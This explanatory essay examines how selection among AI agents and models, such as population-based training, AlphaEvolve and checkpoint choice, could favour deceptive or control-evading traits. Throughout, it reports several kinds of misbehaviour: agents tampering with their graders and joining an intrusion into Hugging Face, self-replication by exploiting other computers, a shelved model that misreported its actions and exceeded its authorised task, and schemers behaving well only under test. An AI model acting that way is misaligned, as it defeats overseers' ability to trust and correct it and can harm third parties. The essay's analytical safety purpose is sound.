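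By the standard of Müller and colleagues, the risk depends on what the score rewards. Playing Capture the Flag well gave DeepMind's agents no obvious way to evade their researchers. The risk would be greater with language-model agents selected for completing long tasks on real computers, because the ability to get around obstacles would help them both complete tasks and escape control.

Harris's model fits the Darwin Gödel Machine better than PBT because PBT agents don't design their successors. His result about deception still applies to PBT whenever an agent can raise its score by deceiving the evaluator. Lo and Zhao's concern about accuracy also applies, since the script can favour helpful agents only as reliably as the score identifies them. Their concern about autonomy doesn't apply to standard PBT, because an overwritten agent cannot restore itself.

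### How a breeder can lose control

A breeder scenario can gradually turn into an ecosystem as agents gain influence over their evaluation, their copying, or the choice of selection criterion.

Once agents can influence their evaluation, selection favours any means of getting a high score, even ones the breeder never intended. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a test of capabilities, so it doesn't show that selection among agents produced the behaviour. But if an agent in a PBT run raised its score by tampering, the script would copy that agent, and the tendency to tamper would spread. Humans could still stop such a run if they noticed the tampering.

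An agent that can copy itself no longer needs a high score to multiply. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. For selection to take over, the copies would also have to differ in ways that later copies inherit. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without this kind of variation. But AI systems might not have to wait for random mutations. According to Open Forum, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them and add it to itself.

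Agents can also gain copies by influencing the people who decide what gets copied. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, which the systems could use to acquire further capabilities, including replication. Humans would still approve each copy, but based on false information.

If agents help to choose the criterion, they can change which traits selection favours without altering a score or making a copy. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, already uses reviewer agents to help judge coding agents. Developers who hand more of their research to AI systems may also let those systems write the tests that determine which models to keep. If a model tended to choose tests on which similar models did well, its lineage could spread even though the engineers' script still copied the highest scorers.

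## Which of these methods do frontier developers use, and how strongly do they select?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable language models, publish little about how they train them. Of the methods covered so far, evolutionary search over programs appears to be the only one that any of them has publicly described as a regular part of its work on language models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this method to find code that makes training faster, but it doesn't evolve the models themselves. Every frontier developer also selects among models in a looser sense, by choosing which training runs and finished models to keep and build on.

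### What developers have disclosed about PBT, ES and merging

No developer appears to have described training a frontier language model with PBT, probably partly because of the computing power required. Jaderberg and colleagues got consistent improvements with populations of 20 to 40, and training even 20 copies of a large model would take about 20 times the computing power of a single run. PBT needs far less on small models or in short stages of training, and a company could use it there without publishing anything. The lack of published accounts is therefore better evidence against the use of PBT to train whole frontier models than against smaller uses.

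The published work on ES for language models is research. Qiu and colleagues, at Cognizant AI Lab, MIT and UT Austin, used openly available models and describe reinforcement learning as the predominant fine-tuning method. ES saves a good deal of memory because it only runs the model, without computing gradients through it. It also needs just one score for a whole response, so nobody has to work out which part of a long answer earned the reward. But a developer who switched to standard ES for these advantages would still have no competing lineages.

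Evolutionary model merging builds a new model from the weights of existing ones. Akiba and colleagues published a version in 2025, and Qiu and colleagues list merging among the popular ways of combining evolution with language models. In a simple form with two parents, A and B, the weights in layer k of the new model are

w_k = a_k w_k(A) + (1 − a_k) w_k(B),

where a_k is the share taken from A. For a model with 32 layers, the program then has to find 32 good numbers instead of billions of weights. It tries several lists of numbers, tests the model that each one produces, and makes new lists from the best. Selection therefore acts on the recipe, while the parent models stay as they were. A disposition stored in one parent's weights may come through the blend intact, weakened or not at all, which makes heredity less reliable than in PBT. Public documents don't settle whether any frontier developer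 searches for recipes in this way. Developers can also average several models in proportions they choose by hand, which involves no evolutionary search.

### How AlphaEvolve breeds programs

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies instructions, a working program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any proposed program and scores it. The system then repeats four steps, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes in outline:

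1. It picks some of the better-scoring programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models from Google's Gemini family write changed versions. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies fewer but better suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best of them go into the database and can become parents in later rounds.

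Always deriving new programs from the current best one would soon fill the database with near-copies of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. The other, called MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best in each group, so a long program doesn't have to beat a short one to survive.

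AlphaEvolve meets Lewontin's three conditions because its programs differ, they resemble their parents, and the better ones have more offspring. But the selected programs are things like routines for multiplying matrices, which can't observe the database or do anything to stay in it beyond scoring well. The Gemini models that write the mutations don't compete in the search, and the programs' scores don't affect the models' weights.

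### Google's uses of AlphaEvolve in training Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training, which sped up that routine by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken about 4% to 5% of the training time. The system also simplified a circuit in one of Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI, and found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

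A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next TPUs. In two days it found rules for managing a cache, a store of recently used data, a task that had previously taken people months. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time. Other companies now use the system too, including Klarna, a payments company, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) had announced a private preview for some customers, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026. All these results come from Google's own announcements, but they are specific enough to establish production use.

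A faster multiplication routine should give nearly the same answers as the slow one, so Gemini ends up with about the same weights sooner. Code that selects training data or defines the error that gradient descent reduces would instead change what the model learns. Google DeepMind's 2026 update lists synthetic data generation and "neural network building blocks" among AlphaEvolve's applications, but doesn't link either to Gemini. Evolved code used in these ways would give selection an indirect influence on a model's dispositions, although models still wouldn't compete for survival.

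AlphaEvolve has also helped to build probes for monitoring Gemini. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for example to detect a harmful request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs, starting from a standard one. The search selected among probe designs without changing Gemini itself, and it closed about half the gap in test error between the standard design and the best possible performance.

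### Choosing among checkpoints and models

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. They may start several runs with different data or settings, compare the results and continue with the best. Later they decide which finished model to release and what to build its successor from.

By Godfrey-Smith's standard, the evolutionary process isn't complete until something new descends from the winner. To produce a descendant, a developer may train the winning weights further, reuse the winner's data, or carry its design over to a new model. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, counts all three as inheritance, but they pass on very different things. Further training starts with whatever dispositions the weights contain, while a new model with the same design has to learn its dispositions again from its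 data.

It can be hard to tell what a developer has selected against, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model had not quite met the bar. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also attributes the decision to safety standards.

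The decision kept one version of a model from reaching the public, but it may not have ended the model's lineage. Language models usually begin as a base model, trained on a large body of text, which later training turns into an assistant or agent. If OpenAI went on training the same base model, it discarded only the later changes. That would remove any tendency towards deception those changes had introduced, but a tendency already in the base model would remain and have to be trained away again.

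OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article on the Russian-language site InfoCity. The article describes higher scores, lower costs, expanded monitoring and stricter filters, but not the model's ancestry, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra was derived from GPT-6.1.

Either way, OpenAI selected against deception in this case, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a competent breeder. It could do so because its tests detected the behaviour, and a model that misreported its actions only in situations the tests didn't cover would have passed.

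### Measuring the strength of selection in bits

One way to measure selection is to ask how far the next generation departs from a random draw. Suppose there are N candidates, and candidate i contributes a share p_i of the next generation. Under random choice each would contribute 1/N on average. The strength of selection, in bits, is

D = Σ p_i log₂(N p_i).

Candidates with no successors add nothing to the sum, and a candidate that doubles its share gains one bit.

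If a developer trains 16 candidates and keeps only the best, that candidate's share rises from 1/16 to 1, so D = log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In a PBT round that replaces the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth, each top agent's share doubles, a gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The top agents and their copies then make up 40% of the population, and the shares of the middle 60% don't change, so D = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 bits.

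The same choices can also be expressed as changes in average score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that a tendency to evade control has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, as in the earlier calculation about breeding for ability:

| Choice | Strength | Rise in average score | Rise in evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of 16 | 4 bits | 1.77 standard deviations | 0.53 |
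| One PBT round in a large population | 0.4 bits | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.17 |

The choice provides at most four bits of information, and luck reduces that because it contributes to any winning score. This seems to have happened in the search for Gemini probes, where the evolved designs improved on the original less in the final test than their validation results had suggested. Such a gap is common when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

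A single choice also has a limited effect on a rare trait. Suppose 1% of candidates have a disposition that guarantees first place. The chance that at least one of 16 has it is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, so the winner lacks it 85% of the time. A disposition found in one candidate in a million would be very unlikely to appear among the 16. Choosing once among a few models can amplify traits that training often produces, but it can't build complex ones.

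Repeated selection can convey more information. Ten generations of choosing the best of 16 could convey up to 40 bits if successors inherited the traits their parents were selected for and each generation brought new variation. PBT can repeat its choices much faster, although its 0.4 bits per round can't simply be added up. A lineage that always ranks at the top can gain a full bit in a round, as the one with the trick did in three consecutive rounds in the example with 20 agents. But it can gain only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, before it fills the population, and further selection then requires new variation.

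Between two such choices, a model may go through thousands of gradient updates. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 updates by reinforcement learning, each using 1,000 episodes that end in success or failure. Each result carries at most one bit, so the rewards carry at most a million bits, compared with 4 bits for the choice among 16 models. The actual total is lower because a result carries only 0.47 bits on average if the model succeeds 90% of the time, and many episodes provide the same information. But the total would have to be 250,000 times lower than the maximum to equal the 4 bits from the choice.

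Gradient descent uses rewards to calculate a change to every weight, whereas developers choosing among finished models can only accept or reject what training has already produced. This is a good reason to expect most of a frontier model's behaviour to come from gradient training.

But the number of bits doesn't show which traits they concern. A million bits about whether code passes its tests may contain no information about whether the model resists deletion, and then even weak selection can be the only systematic pressure on that trait. The outer loop may also reward something that gradient training penalizes, as it did in the tests by Krueger and colleagues. A bit's effect also depends on when it comes. A decision to release or withhold a model conveys at most one bit, but no later training round corrects it before millions of people use the model.

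### A simulation of selection for deceptive beliefs

In a simulation from April 2026, Eicher studied what happens when developers keep choosing models by an imperfect test. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, a, which is its effect on the test, and a true value, v, which is the good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm, so that a is positive and v is negative. None of the beliefs involves a motive or a plan to deceive.

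A model's fitness, F, is roughly the average alignment signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets how strongly the test decides. True value has no effect on reproduction except through its correlation with the alignment signal, ρ. If both numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

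1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

This is 25% when the signal says nothing about true value and about 10% when ρ is 0.8.

In the simplest version, children were exact copies of their parents, and Eicher ran each setting 50 times. The final share of deceptive beliefs averaged 34.7% with ρ at zero, so selection on the test had made them more common, but it was zero with a perfect signal. Raising β made the population settle sooner but hardly changed its final makeup. That fits the limit on bits, since selection without mutation can only use up the variation it starts with.

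A later version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Eicher calls this troubling, but comparing these percentages may exaggerate the effect of selection. The neutral cluster was centred only slightly above zero on both numbers, so some of its beliefs could also have looked good and done harm from the start.

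Mutation made a larger difference. At the strongest selection in this part of the study, random changes to the children's beliefs raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But under mutation, the populations' true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083, as selection went from weak to strong.

Eicher then tried to improve the test. Making the alignment signal track true value better over time reduced deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. When Eicher combined both measures with mutation, deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points, true value rose and test scores stayed about the same. He didn't test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary for this result.

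Eicher simulated independent numbers and trained no models. In a real network, one disposition can affect many behaviours at once, and developers use several kinds of evidence besides a test score. The simulation is most useful for the narrower point that harmful traits can spread through repeated selection for good test results alone, even if no model is trying to survive.

### What the choice reveals about motives

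In Mallen and Shlegeris's 2025 behavioral selection model, gradient training and developers' choices together select for cognitive patterns whose behavior in training leads to their own influence after release. High reward alone isn't enough for a pattern to gain that influence, because the developer must also deploy the AI model that contains it.

A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names the three equally fit kinds of agent from the coding example in the first section. A "fitness-seeker" cares about reward itself, though the term also covers agents that want influence after release for its own sake. A "schemer" has a distant aim, and a "kludge" has a patchwork of habits. The fitness-seeker comes closest to evolved self-interest because it values what selection rewards, while a schemer wants to last only as a means to its aim.

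We therefore can't infer a motive from the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A model might exceed its authority because finishing the task had usually earned reward, with no further aim. Rejecting such a model removes a bad habit that showed up in the tests. But a schemer that understood the tests would behave well in them, so choosing the best-behaved candidate could favour it.

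The model also leaves out a great deal, according to the follow-up itself. An AI system may revise its aims by reflecting on them, and this reflection might be the main source of its motives. The post compares this with humans, whose motives owe much to culture as well as to selection among their ancestors. It predicts that AI motives will change after release as systems gain memory and communicate more. Behaviour acquired in that way could spread between models without any developer choosing it.

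### When AI systems help to choose

Counting bits also shows how selection can shift from people to AI systems while people still make the final decision. Suppose an AI system runs 1,024 small experiments and presents the 16 most promising results, from which a researcher picks one. Of the 10 bits of selection, the AI system contributed 6 and the researcher 4. If the system's shortlist favoured models like itself, the researcher could choose carefully and still never see the alternatives.

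Developers are moving toward having AI do more of their AI research. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for AI self-improvement, the company's measure of how far a system can speed up the development of new AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The percentage covers research work in general, so it doesn't measure how often Claude decides which data, runs or models the company keeps.
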